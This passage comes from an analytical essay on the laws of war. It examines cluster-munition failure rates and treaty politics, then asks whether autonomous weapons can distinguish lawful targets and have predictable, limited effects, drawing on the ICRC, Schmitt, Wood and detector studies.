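From 2015, the Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105 in its war against the Houthi movement in Yemen. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six strikes and found canisters with skeets still attached after three of them. One strike, on 15 February 2016, hit a cement factory's quarry in Amran. Factory workers photographed a canister with all four skeets in place, two more canisters with two skeets each, and one unexploded skeet on the ground. If they all came from one bomb, at least nine of its 40 skeets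 had failed, or more than a fifth. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, nine duds would be expected from about 900 skeets, the load of more than 22 bombs.

The researchers visited places that had remnants, so these figures are not averages. Textron's claim may also be consistent with them. The American export rule counts only submunitions that remain unexploded "after arming", and a skeet that never leaves its canister has probably not armed, though that distinction would not reassure a farmer who finds one.

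The sensors are harder to judge than the fuzes. The strikes in Yemen wounded at least five civilians, including a woman and two children in their homes in the port town of Hodaida. Human Rights Watch found no damaged armoured vehicles at any of the sites, and no sign that the attacks had involved any. Textron's spokesman said the bomb was made to attack armoured vehicles and that the company was not to blame if somebody dropped it too close to civilians. It is not known whether the skeets that hurt people had detected a false target, or had detected none and self-destructed overhead as designed. Either way, an air force had released them where people lived and where there were apparently no armoured vehicles, and even a sensor that recognises tanks reliably gives little protection when it is used in such a place.

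Saudi Arabia admitted to using the CBU-105 once, against a camp in Hajja governorate in April 2015, according to a briefing note from Human Rights Watch. The United Arab Emirates also owned the bomb but denied using it in Yemen. A diplomat said this was because of the convention, although the country has not joined it. Textron has since stopped making the bomb.

### The weaker protocol that states refused

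Most of the large military powers did not join the 2008 convention. They preferred to negotiate in the CCW, where any of them could block a decision. The CCW talks had failed to produce a text in 2008, and they reached a decisive point at a review conference in Geneva in November 2011.

The draft protocol considered at that conference would have banned cluster munitions produced before 1980. Newer ones would have remained lawful if they had one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, or a low enough failure rate. The M85 would have met these requirements. States could have put off complying with them for up to 12 years. The United States argued that the protocol would take millions of old munitions out of service in countries that were not going to join the convention, and that those countries held most of the world's stocks.

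This was a serious argument, since a partial rule for the main users could have protected more people than a strict rule for states that hardly used the weapons. But some 50 states, most of them parties to the 2008 convention, said they could not accept the text, and the talks, which required consensus, collapsed. These states objected that one safeguard was not enough, and the evidence from Lebanon supported this objection. They also feared that a new treaty would give legal cover to weapons that an existing treaty had banned. The ICRC shared this concern and warned against adopting humanitarian rules weaker than those already in force.

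No CCW protocol on cluster munitions has followed. The states that blocked the draft preserved the stronger norm, but this left the countries with the largest stockpiles without a rule specific to these weapons.

### The case for keeping them

Governments outside the convention mainly argue that cluster munitions are militarily necessary. One cluster shell can cover an area that would otherwise take many ordinary shells, which is valuable against spread-out troops and vehicles or when ammunition is short. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, said that giving up cluster munitions "would put the lives of our soldiers" and of allied troops at risk, as quoted in Mother Jones' *How US Cluster Bombs Banned by Most Countries Ended Up in Yemen*.

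Another objection is cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that China, Russia and South Korea say they cannot afford to replace all their submunitions with sensor-fuzed ones. A CBU-105 cost about 360,000 dollars at the time of the Saudi purchase. The states that banned landmines had refused to exempt self-destructing mines, partly because only rich armies could afford them, but in 2008 they accepted an exemption with much the same drawback. Under that exemption, Sweden could sell BONUS shells. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that the US Army ordered 1,250 of them in 2018 for 71 million dollars. By then, American policy allowed the purchase of cluster munitions that met any of several conditions, one of which was that the convention did not prohibit them.

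Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. There is no confirmed case of a party to the convention using them. The United States is moving further from the convention. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia joined it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions held in Türkiye.

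### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania had never owned or used cluster munitions (Lieber Institute, *When Security Prevails*), but its parliament voted on 18 July 2024 to leave the convention, by 103 votes to one with three abstentions (Perminas, 2024). The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and left the treaty with 111 parties, until Vanuatu joined that September. The presidency of the parties' annual meeting described the withdrawal as the first time any state had renounced a humanitarian disarmament treaty (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania's Deposit of Instrument*, 2024). The withdrawals from the landmine treaty came later.

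Lithuania's government argued that the convention limited the fighting power of the country and of allied forces on its territory. It had also hoped that signing early would encourage the other states in the region to join, according to its notification in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024). Russia, Poland, Latvia and Estonia never joined.

Lithuania also made a technical argument, which the ministers whose countries left the landmine treaty did not. It said that cluster munitions had seen "significant advancements" since 2008, and that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms now reduced the humanitarian concerns. Norwegian People's Aid rejects this and reissued the M85 study in response. It knows of no new submunition that changes the study's main conclusions, and denies that any could achieve a failure rate of 1 per cent in combat. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for the ban, so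 it is not neutral, but it has cleared submunitions in more than 20 countries. Lithuania's claim needs evidence from combat, which nobody has produced.

The charity's list of alternatives to cluster munitions includes sensor-fuzed weapons. Lithuania could have bought BONUS shells, which are sensor-fuzed, without leaving the convention. It had to leave only if it wanted the option of using weapons that scatter more submunitions or whose submunitions do not search for a target.

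## Whether an autonomous weapon can be aimed at lawful targets only

The next step in the argument from precedent is the claim that autonomous weapons cannot discriminate. A weapon fails the aiming test if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective. The users of a V-2 or an Orkan rocket chose its target but could not be sure how close to it the rocket would land. An autonomous weapon may strike within a metre of whatever it selects, but its user cannot be sure what it will select, because the user chooses only a target profile, an area and a length of time.

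The ICRC argues that whether users can limit an autonomous weapon to lawful targets depends on the kind of target. Users do not know what will trigger a strike, or when or where, so they have to judge at activation whether every strike that might follow would be lawful. But people and objects can gain or lose protection between activation and strike, and the weapon's target profile contains only what sensors can measure. Users can therefore rely on a profile only if it matches things whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the weapon strikes.

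### Radars and requisitioned trucks

Suppose an officer gives a loitering munition two hours to search a valley for the signal of one type of enemy radar. A working radar of that type will almost certainly still be a military objective when the munition finds it. The enemy has also requisitioned flatbed trucks to carry troops to the front, so the officer programs a second munition to search for trucks of that shape. According to the ICRC, a requisitioned civilian vehicle contributes to military action only while it is doing this job. On the way back, the truck may be carrying refugees, but it will still match the shape the munition is searching for.

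A military radar is a military objective by nature, while a civilian truck that soldiers have taken over is one by use. Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets and warships, keep their status for longer and look less like civilian objects. In an example from the ICRC, a target profile is based on an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. A profile for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily match the trucks of fleeing civilians. Objectives by purpose are harder still, because somebody has to work out what the enemy intends to do with a hotel or a bridge. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which is close to what armed forces do now.

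This restriction would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them. A burnt-out tank is still shaped like a tank, but attacking it offers no military advantage. Some armies use the same armoured vehicle to carry troops and, with a red cross painted on it, to carry the wounded, whom the law protects. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that missiles that home in on radar signals may hit a civilian radar station, and that anti-tank weapons that detect sound or ground vibrations may mistake farm or construction machinery for armour.

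The ICRC's proposal would also rule out some lawful targets. Wood notes that equipment shortages have led both Russia and Ukraine to use civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and move assault troops quickly. An army may attack a van full of assault troops, but under the proposal it could not send an autonomous weapon to look for one. This would be a real military disadvantage, but the example also shows why the ICRC wants the rule, since a van carrying assault troops may be the same model as one carrying the wounded or a family.

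### Civilians who fight and soldiers who stop

A person's status can change faster than a truck's. Civilians lose their protection when they take a direct part in hostilities, but much of what counts as taking part looks like ordinary life. Wood's examples include keeping lookout, carrying supplies to combat units and directing mortar fire by mobile phone. A camera can detect a woman on a roof with a phone at her ear, but not whether she is reporting a tank's position or talking to her sister. The ICRC argues that people already find such judgements about conduct and intent difficult, and that nobody can convert them into numerical values for a target profile.

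Surrender or a disabling wound can turn a soldier from a lawful target into a protected person within seconds. According to the ICRC, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Wounded soldiers do not behave in any standard way. One may lie unconscious, another may gesture incoherently from pain, and another may move towards the enemy line to get medical care. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, and it asks states to ban anti-personnel ones.

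The aiming test concerns only the danger to civilians, because an attack is legally indiscriminate only if it is liable to hit civilians or their property along with military targets. A weapon that kills wounded soldiers in a trench, with no civilians nearby, does not meet that definition. It may still break the rules that protect people who are *hors de combat* and ban denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that swarms of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could break these rules. So an autonomous weapon could be unlawful to use against soldiers without being indiscriminate in the sense that the argument from precedent needs.

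### The case that the law limits uses, not weapons

In 2012 Human Rights Watch claimed that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to sense the difference between soldiers and civilians. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Schmitt answered that even a weapon without this ability could be lawful, because not every battlefield contains civilians. An army could send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or a warship could launch it on the high seas, far from any shipping route. Using the same weapon on a road shared with civilians would be unlawful. Schmitt compares the weapon to the Scud missile, which he also considers lawful in itself.

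Schmitt nevertheless accepts that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves. An anti-personnel weapon designed for cities must be able to tell civilians from combatants, or it is indiscriminate however it is used. A weapon meant for empty areas needs a limit on its range or running time so that it cannot move into populated ones.

Schmitt and the ICRC disagree partly about how to apply the standard of normal use. For Schmitt, a weapon fails the test only if there are "no circumstances, given its intended use," in which people could use it discriminately. The ICRC requires that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all of its normal or expected circumstances. A drone that an army buys for both deserts and towns, but that works properly only in deserts, would pass Schmitt's test and fail the ICRC's. Read literally, the ICRC's test is too strict, because it would also condemn much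 ordinary artillery, which armies expect to fire into towns as well as across open country, and which the ICRC does not call indiscriminate by nature. But Schmitt's test lets an army justify a weapon by its minor uses, even though a weapon intended mainly for towns should have to work in towns.

Some of the factual claims in Schmitt's article are out of date. He wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board" and that the United States planned to develop only human-supervised ones for local defence, so a ban would be premature. The first claim was true only under a narrow definition, since the CAPTOR mine had been in service since 1979. The second described American plans at the time, but the ICRC now lists offensive loitering munitions among the systems that militaries are investing in. These developments do not undermine Schmitt's legal argument, but his objection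 that a ban would be premature is now much weaker.

Wood makes the same argument more broadly, saying that distinction regulates what people do with weapons and not the weapons themselves. A rifle or a bomb does not distinguish civilians from combatants, and the law does not require it to. He is right about most of the rules, but he understates one that he quotes, the rule on weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective. His more specific arguments about surrender and wounds are stronger.

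The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Wood cites this wording against critics who assume that a machine would have to read a soldier's intentions, because it requires soldiers to make their intention clear. Soldiers do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, showing a white flag, or calling out. Aircraft can waggle their wings and ships can lower their flags. The soldier must also stop fighting, so shouting "I surrender" while still shooting gives no protection. Wood thinks machines can recognise such patterns reliably, and mentions South Korean sentry guns that reportedly demand surrender and recognise several signs of it.

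A machine can recognise some surrenders without reading minds, but that does not show it would recognise most real ones. A sentry gun watches a fixed strip of ground where an intruder can stop and put up both hands, but soldiers under attack from a drone may have a few seconds, one usable arm and no idea which gesture the software accepts. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut pleaded with improvised gestures to the crew of a Ukrainian drone, who understood him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone to their lines. A designer could program a weapon to hold fire whenever a person's behaviour was unclear, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to make their behaviour unclear, and the army that owned the weapon would be tempted to change the setting.

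The Protocol forbids attacks on people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. Wood argues that what an attacker should recognise depends on what the attacker can find out. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and see that he has lost a limb. A pilot strafing the same trench can do neither, and the law does not require it. Since the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial held after the Second World War, lawyers have judged commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood reasons that if a pilot may attack without knowing who is already wounded, an army may sometimes use a machine that is equally unable to tell.

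The comparison works well for a munition that dives once, from a great height, at a vehicle, but less well for a small drone with a good camera that hovers ten metres above one man. An operator would see that he had dropped his rifle and was holding his stomach. An army that removes the operator gives up this information, and the duty to take all feasible precautions applies to that choice too. The army may reply that enemy jamming made a video link impossible, which is often the reason for automating the final part of a drone's flight. Wood concedes that an autonomous weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful. He thinks autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or their users must avoid the problem by how they use them, for example by sending each one to make a single strike.

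### A bomb or a drone

Wood tests his view on an imaginary command centre in a city. Besides the soldiers, five to ten civilians work in the building, and Wood assumes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their combat dress and kill them all. It would also kill three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker knows all this in advance.

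In Wood's view, using the drone does not violate distinction. The attacker directs either weapon at the command centre, and the bomb is even less able than the drone to distinguish a cleaner from a general. If the bomb is lawful, the drone must be lawful too. The attacker may have to choose the drone, because the law requires attackers to use the available means that will do the least harm to civilians.

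Critics would object that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone makes her the target. Wood answers that only people, not machines, can attack, and that the person who launched the drone aimed it at the building. The ICRC, however, treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. On that view, the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and the user launched the drone knowing that some such shots were likely. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as one attack, so the law does not clearly settle the matter.

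Wood's answer is attractive for a single building, where the drone saves several lives, but it becomes less convincing as the area grows. If an attacker could name the enemy forces in a whole district as the target, every civilian whom the drones shot by mistake would count as incidental harm. Article 51(5) of the Protocol forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, and it would make little sense to let an attacker do the same with a search area.

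### What software can recognise

The best published evidence concerns vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. They measured how accurately it found, identified and located each vehicle using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage but only 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Its score was lowest with foliage, at 54.1, compared with 60.4 for netting. When the researchers used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9.

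The test was easier than combat in one respect, because most photographs were ground-level close-ups that showed the vehicle clearly. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. That matters to an army trying to avoid hitting its own tanks, but the test provides little information about the risk to civilians, because it included only military types and no buses or tractors that the detector could mistake for them. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tests whether software can still identify vehicles in partly covered pictures, and it has the same limitation because all 18 of its vehicle types are military.

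*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic pictures. Its 3,316 video frames, from sites in France and Norway, show people, cars, vans and armoured vehicles, sometimes behind trees or in snow and rain. The researchers tested eight families of ready-made detectors, none trained on military data. The best scored about 29 out of 100. None scored more than 10, on a stricter version of the scale, for small objects seen from the air (under about 32 pixels across).

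Some of the errors behind these low scores were harmless, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel, and a manufacturer with its own military pictures would presumably do much better. But even a perfect score would not have shown that the system could distinguish military targets from civilian objects, because Liezenga and colleagues put tanks and family cars in a single class called "vehicle". They note that a human would still have to assess how threatening each detected object was.

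Other researchers are testing detection in harder conditions. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) prepared grey-scale, thermal, night-vision and obscured images to compare how well detection from drones works in each. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents a method for deceiving detectors by editing images so that vehicles blend in with nearby grass, trees or buildings but keep their shape.

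Camouflage mostly causes a weapon to miss lawful targets, which wastes the weapon but does not directly hurt civilians. It can endanger them indirectly, because a user whose weapons keep flying past camouflaged tanks may be tempted to lower the degree of similarity that triggers a strike. The weapons will then hit more tanks, but also more civilian vehicles such as tractors. Fighters who disguise themselves or their vehicles as civilian create the same temptation, and they deceive human soldiers too.

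When the targets are people, the basic difficulty is what the software learns to recognise. Shatnawi (2026), in *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset*, published 7,985 images for training software to interpret pictures from drones. They contain 3,240 examples labelled "soldier" and 4,492 labelled "people", and the only other labels are for tanks and drones. A detector trained on these images could learn who looks like a soldier but not who has surrendered, because surrendering soldiers have no separate label. It would probably classify a fighter in jeans as an ordinary person. Wood writes that machines can already recognise combat dress, which is plausible, but he gives no error rate.

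Recognising wounds is harder, even for robots designed to look for them. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes robots that examine casualties in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team photographed actors and mannequins with artificial injuries, about 500 distinct victims in the second year. Two of its methods performed reasonably well overall but could not reliably identify severe bleeding, so the team trained another classifier for that. A weapon would have to detect wounds in someone its software had already matched to a target profile, possibly from farther away and with less time.

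### The record in combat

The Patriot, an American air-defence system that Schmitt counts as a human-supervised autonomous weapon, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March the system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In April another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. These cases show that a person who can intervene may not correct the system's mistake, but they are more than 20 years old and, because the victims were not civilians, are not strictly evidence about distinction.

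A human decision does not guarantee distinction, because people also make such mistakes. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was descending to attack. The ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

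The best-known report of an autonomous attack on people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel that monitored the arms embargo reported that drones and other weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not state that any Kargu-2 was operating autonomously when it struck, or that one had killed anybody, though many news stories presented the report as the first case of an autonomous weapon killing someone. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. Retreating fighters are also lawful targets unless they surrender, so the report is not evidence that the weapon failed to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. The ICRC cites the report only in a footnote on the growing military interest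 in offensive systems.

In Ukraine, both sides have fitted drones with software that keeps them flying towards a target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. In most publicly known cases, the operator has already picked the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition. The think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures measure how often drones reach targets that people chose, so they are not evidence that a drone would choose targets correctly itself.

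Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. This is one side's account of an enemy weapon, and it includes no count of what the drone has struck. Performance at the front line would also be a poor guide to performance elsewhere, because most civilians have fled the areas where small drones are most active.

### The same weapon in two places

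The number of civilians nearby affects the result more than most descriptions of a weapon's accuracy suggest. Take an imaginary anti-personnel weapon that strikes 90 per cent of the soldiers it sees and 2 per cent of the civilians. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any test. The expected number of people hit in each group is the number present multiplied by the strike rate:

| Place | Soldiers present | Civilians present | Soldiers hit | Civilians hit |
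|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty farmland | 50 | 10 | 45 | 0.2 |
| Town | 50 | 5,000 | 45 | 100 |

On the farmland, more than 99 per cent of the people the weapon hits are soldiers. In the town, only 31 per cent are, although the weapon recognises people just as well there. To reduce the number of civilians hit in the town to an average of 0.2, the designers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25,000.

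The calculation assumes that the weapon scans each person once and has enough ammunition. If it scanned every civilian ten times, with an independent 2 per cent chance of error each time, it would strike about 18 per cent of them, or more than 900 people in the town. The true figure would be lower because real errors are not independent. Software that mistakes a man's umbrella for a rifle will probably do so again. A weapon with a single warhead would hit only one person, but in the town that person would more likely be a civilian than a soldier.

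Patriot crews in 2003 had a similar problem in the air. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged, a system could classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still shoot down a friendly one.

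Because the imaginary weapon has the same sensors and software in both places, its error rate alone cannot make it indiscriminate by nature. Like the Orkan rocket, it could be lawful in open country and unlawful in a city. It is lawful under the American test because it can be used lawfully on farmland. Under the normal-use standard, the answer depends on where its army plans to use it. If the army bought it to hunt soldiers in towns, it fails that standard, and Schmitt's concession about urban weapons leads to the same result. A state reviewing the weapon would need to know how often it strikes civilians in the places where the army expects to use it, and how many civilians are likely to be there for each soldier.

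The absence of civilians would not by itself make the weapon safe to use against soldiers. Suppose the 50 soldiers are alone in a trench and ten of them lie wounded and helpless. If the weapon recognises only uniforms, it will strike nine of those ten on average. It passes the aiming test because it endangers no civilians, but a commander who knew this and sent it in anyway would have great difficulty defending the attack.

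The third step of the argument from precedent is therefore false as a claim about all autonomous weapons. A ship's missile defences or a munition that homes in on military radars can pass the aiming test in the places where armed forces normally use them. The claim is much more plausible for weapons that select people in places where civilians live. Even Schmitt would call such a weapon unlawful if it could not tell civilians from lawful targets.

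## Whether the effects of an autonomous weapon can be predicted and limited

An autonomous weapon that recognises lawful targets well may still fail the effects test, because its users may be unable to limit which people and objects it strikes before it runs out of fuel or ammunition and stops. The weapon does not multiply after release, as a contagious disease does, and each of its warheads has much the same blast as any other warhead of its size.

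The ICRC argues that a weapon fails both tests if its users cannot "understand, predict or explain" how it will respond to what its sensors detect. It calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". A soldier who fires blindly could have looked first, but this weapon's design prevents anyone from foreseeing what it will strike, so the ICRC concludes that it is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is referring to systems with opaque software, systems with software that changes after activation, and swarms.

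### What is unpredictable, and to whom

Image-recognition software usually relies on a neural network, which uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn a picture into a label such as "tank". These numbers come from training rather than from a programmer. Once the developer freezes them, the same picture will normally produce the same label every time. But the developer often cannot tell which features of a picture determine its label, or predict how the network will label a scene unlike those it trained on. Suppose the training photographs showed tanks mostly on mud and buses mostly on tarmac. The network may have learned to recognise mud rather than tanks, and tests that used similar photographs would not reveal the error.

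Military lawyers and commanders know even less than the developer, because they may see little more than test scores. Buchan (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a weapon might distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests, but without a sound technical explanation, this success may be "more luck than judgement".

Software that keeps learning after activation is harder to predict because the version used in a strike has not been tested. For example, a hypothetical weapon that adjusted its target profile after each strike according to how fiercely the target burned might start selecting fuel tankers, including civilian ones. The developer would know the rule for updating the profile, but neither the developer nor the commander could know in advance what the weapon would encounter or how its profile would change as a result.

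The ICRC describes this danger clearly, but its summary of the weapons it wants to prohibit does not distinguish weapons that keep learning from those whose developers have frozen the software. It lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictable ones, although an army can at least test a frozen network and then use exactly the version that passed.

In a swarm, drones coordinate with each other without an operator directing each one. The designer may know exactly how each drone reacts to its neighbours and still not know what the group will do, because every reaction changes the situation for the others. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the swarm, since ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If each drone treats a neighbour's match as extra evidence that an object is a target, one false match could lead a second drone to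 make the same mistake, then a third, until a dozen attack a tractor that most of them would not have identified as a target on their own. The ICRC says people can predict such a swarm's behaviour only through probability distributions, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects.

### How much uncertainty the law allows

Artillery crews also rely on probabilities, so probabilities alone cannot be the problem with autonomous weapons. A crew doesn't know exactly where the next shell will land, but it knows roughly how far shells of that type scatter at that range. That is enough to justify firing at an enemy battery in open country and holding fire when the battery is beside a school.

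In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood similarly compares autonomous weapons to shells and missiles, which can also drift unforeseeably after launch. He concedes that the behavior of some AI-enabled weapons varies randomly, but denies that this makes them unpredictable "in a fundamental or total way". He judges a weapon by whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission, so a less predictable weapon will have fewer lawful missions.

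The ICRC also asks only that users be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Neither the ICRC nor Wood gives a figure. The judges in *Martić* called the Orkan indiscriminate at a range where it could miss by a kilometre, but they did not say how small a miss would have been acceptable.

A better objection to learned software is that its probability of error is often unknown. Armies have fired common types of shell many thousands of times, and the physics of a shell's flight is the same on every battlefield. Shells that miss also tend to land near the target, so the crew knows which houses are in danger. A detector's error rate is measured on a sample of pictures and holds only where the battlefield resembles that sample. When the detector is wrong, the weapon may strike a tractor far from any real target.

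Tests can reduce this ignorance, but ruling out rare errors takes many tests. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred faultless tests therefore support a claim of less than 1 error in 100. The imaginary anti-personnel weapon in the town needed an error rate of 1 in 25,000, so its makers would have to run about 75,000 faultless tests in conditions like those of the town. Simulations could supply many of these, but somebody would have to show that the simulation resembled the town. Even the M85 submunition, which is much simpler than a neural network, failed far more often in Lebanon than its owners claimed.

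The ICRC's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that learn during an attack, because tests before launch cannot measure the error rate of software that will later change. An engineer could in principle restrict what the software may learn, but users would then be relying on that restriction rather than on the test scores. The argument is weaker against frozen networks, and swarms fall somewhere in between. Nobody can predict each drone's path, but testers can fly the same swarm repeatedly and measure how often it strikes the wrong target.

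Wood does not really defend weapons that learn in use. Blanchard and Taddeo consider autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable. Wood replies in a footnote that their definition covers only systems with learning or similar abilities, and that many weapons under the usual definition are extremely predictable. This is a good reply to a claim about all autonomous weapons, but it does not answer their objection to the weapons they describe.

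### Whether users must be able to explain the weapon

Article 51(4) does not require anyone to explain how a weapon works, and reliable knowledge of what it does seems to be enough to direct it and limit its effects. Deminers work with dogs that have passed tests at finding explosives, even though the handlers cannot say exactly how a dog recognises the smell. Similarly, a commander with good evidence that a munition strikes only one type of radar should not need to know how its software works.

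The ICRC's best answer is a comparison with precision-guided munitions. The user has to know whether a bomb is guided by satellite or by laser, because false signals can mislead a satellite-guided bomb and smoke can defeat a laser-guided one. The user of an autonomous weapon likewise has to know what its sensors measure, what its target profile is, and whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures will affect it. The comparison is persuasive because test results apply to the conditions of the test, and users need to understand the weapon well enough to judge whether current conditions are different. But a good manual and proper training could provide that understanding without explaining every output of a neural network. The effects test does not require anyone to "explain" more than this.

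Being able to explain a weapon's behaviour may matter more after an attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concluded that lawful use of autonomous weapons depends on people being able to foresee a weapon's effects, keep its operation within the rules on attacks, and trace what it does back to whoever is responsible. An investigator who cannot find out why a drone struck an ambulance will struggle to trace the strike to anyone. But that is a problem of accountability, and does not by itself make the weapon indiscriminate.

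Boulanin and colleagues also explain why governments may disagree about how much humans need to understand. Some may think IHL regulates only effects, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others may think it also requires human judgement. The SIPRI researchers leave open how to evaluate unpredictability in advance.

### Interference by the enemy

Weapons are less predictable in war than on a test range, partly because the enemy tries to interfere with them. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a weapon false signals), and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. Buchan gives the example of someone changing a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, add that tampering with training data can make a model misclassify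 targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal.

Such interference differs from bad weather because an enemy can direct it at a weapon's weakest point. The enemy may try thousands of disguises and keep the one that works, so an error rate measured on undisguised vehicles is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform against that disguise. Guided bombs have this problem too, and nobody considers them indiscriminate by nature because of it, but it is a reason to limit what a weapon can do when it makes an error.

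### What limits on time, area and targets achieve

The ICRC argues that users can judge every possible strike in advance only if strict limits reduce the number of outcomes. The effect of such limits is easy to calculate in a simplified case.

Suppose civilians enter a search area at random, on average 0.05 times an hour, or once every 20 hours. If the arrivals are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one arrival in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*). That is about 5 per cent for one hour and 70 per cent for 24. If an area four times as large has four times as many arrivals, the rate rises to 0.2 an hour:

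| Time active | Original area | Four times the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 18% |
| 6 hours | 26% | 70% |
| 24 hours | 70% | 99% |

The figures are illustrative, but they may help explain why American defence leaders worried about the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System as its searches grew wider or longer. A commander who has just checked that a field is empty has good reason to expect it to stay empty for the next hour, but knows little about whether it will be empty at the same time tomorrow.

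Limits on target type reduce the chance that an arrival leads to a strike. If there are 0.05 arrivals an hour and the weapon mistakes one in 50 for a target, the expected rate of mistaken strikes is 0.001 an hour, and the chance of at least one in 24 hours is about 2.4 per cent. A target profile restricted to warships or a particular radar might reduce that chance much further. A limit on the number of strikes does little to prevent the first mistake, but it caps how many times the weapon can repeat it.

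The rate at which real civilians arrive varies. They travel by day, in families and along roads, and the attack itself may cause them to flee through the search area. A commander who measured the rate at midnight would badly underestimate it for the following morning. The calculation is still useful because it shows what the commander has to find out, but a wrong estimate of the rate makes every figure in the table wrong.

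Time also affects the military advantage weighed under the proportionality rule. The ICRC accepts that an army sending loitering munitions against radars during a larger air attack may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. But that attack must be a finite event with defined limits. If the bombers have returned to base and a munition is still circling twelve hours later, destroying a radar may bring much less advantage than the commander expected at launch.

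Some limits are more dependable than others. If an enemy falsifies the satellite signals that a munition uses to stay inside its search area, the munition may leave the area without registering the error. Battery life is a more dependable limit, because a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour on a 30-minute battery cannot get more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, whatever its software calculates. Supervision can also fail, since jamming may cut the link an operator needs to call the weapon off. Where an operator cannot intervene in time, the ICRC wants the weapon to be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

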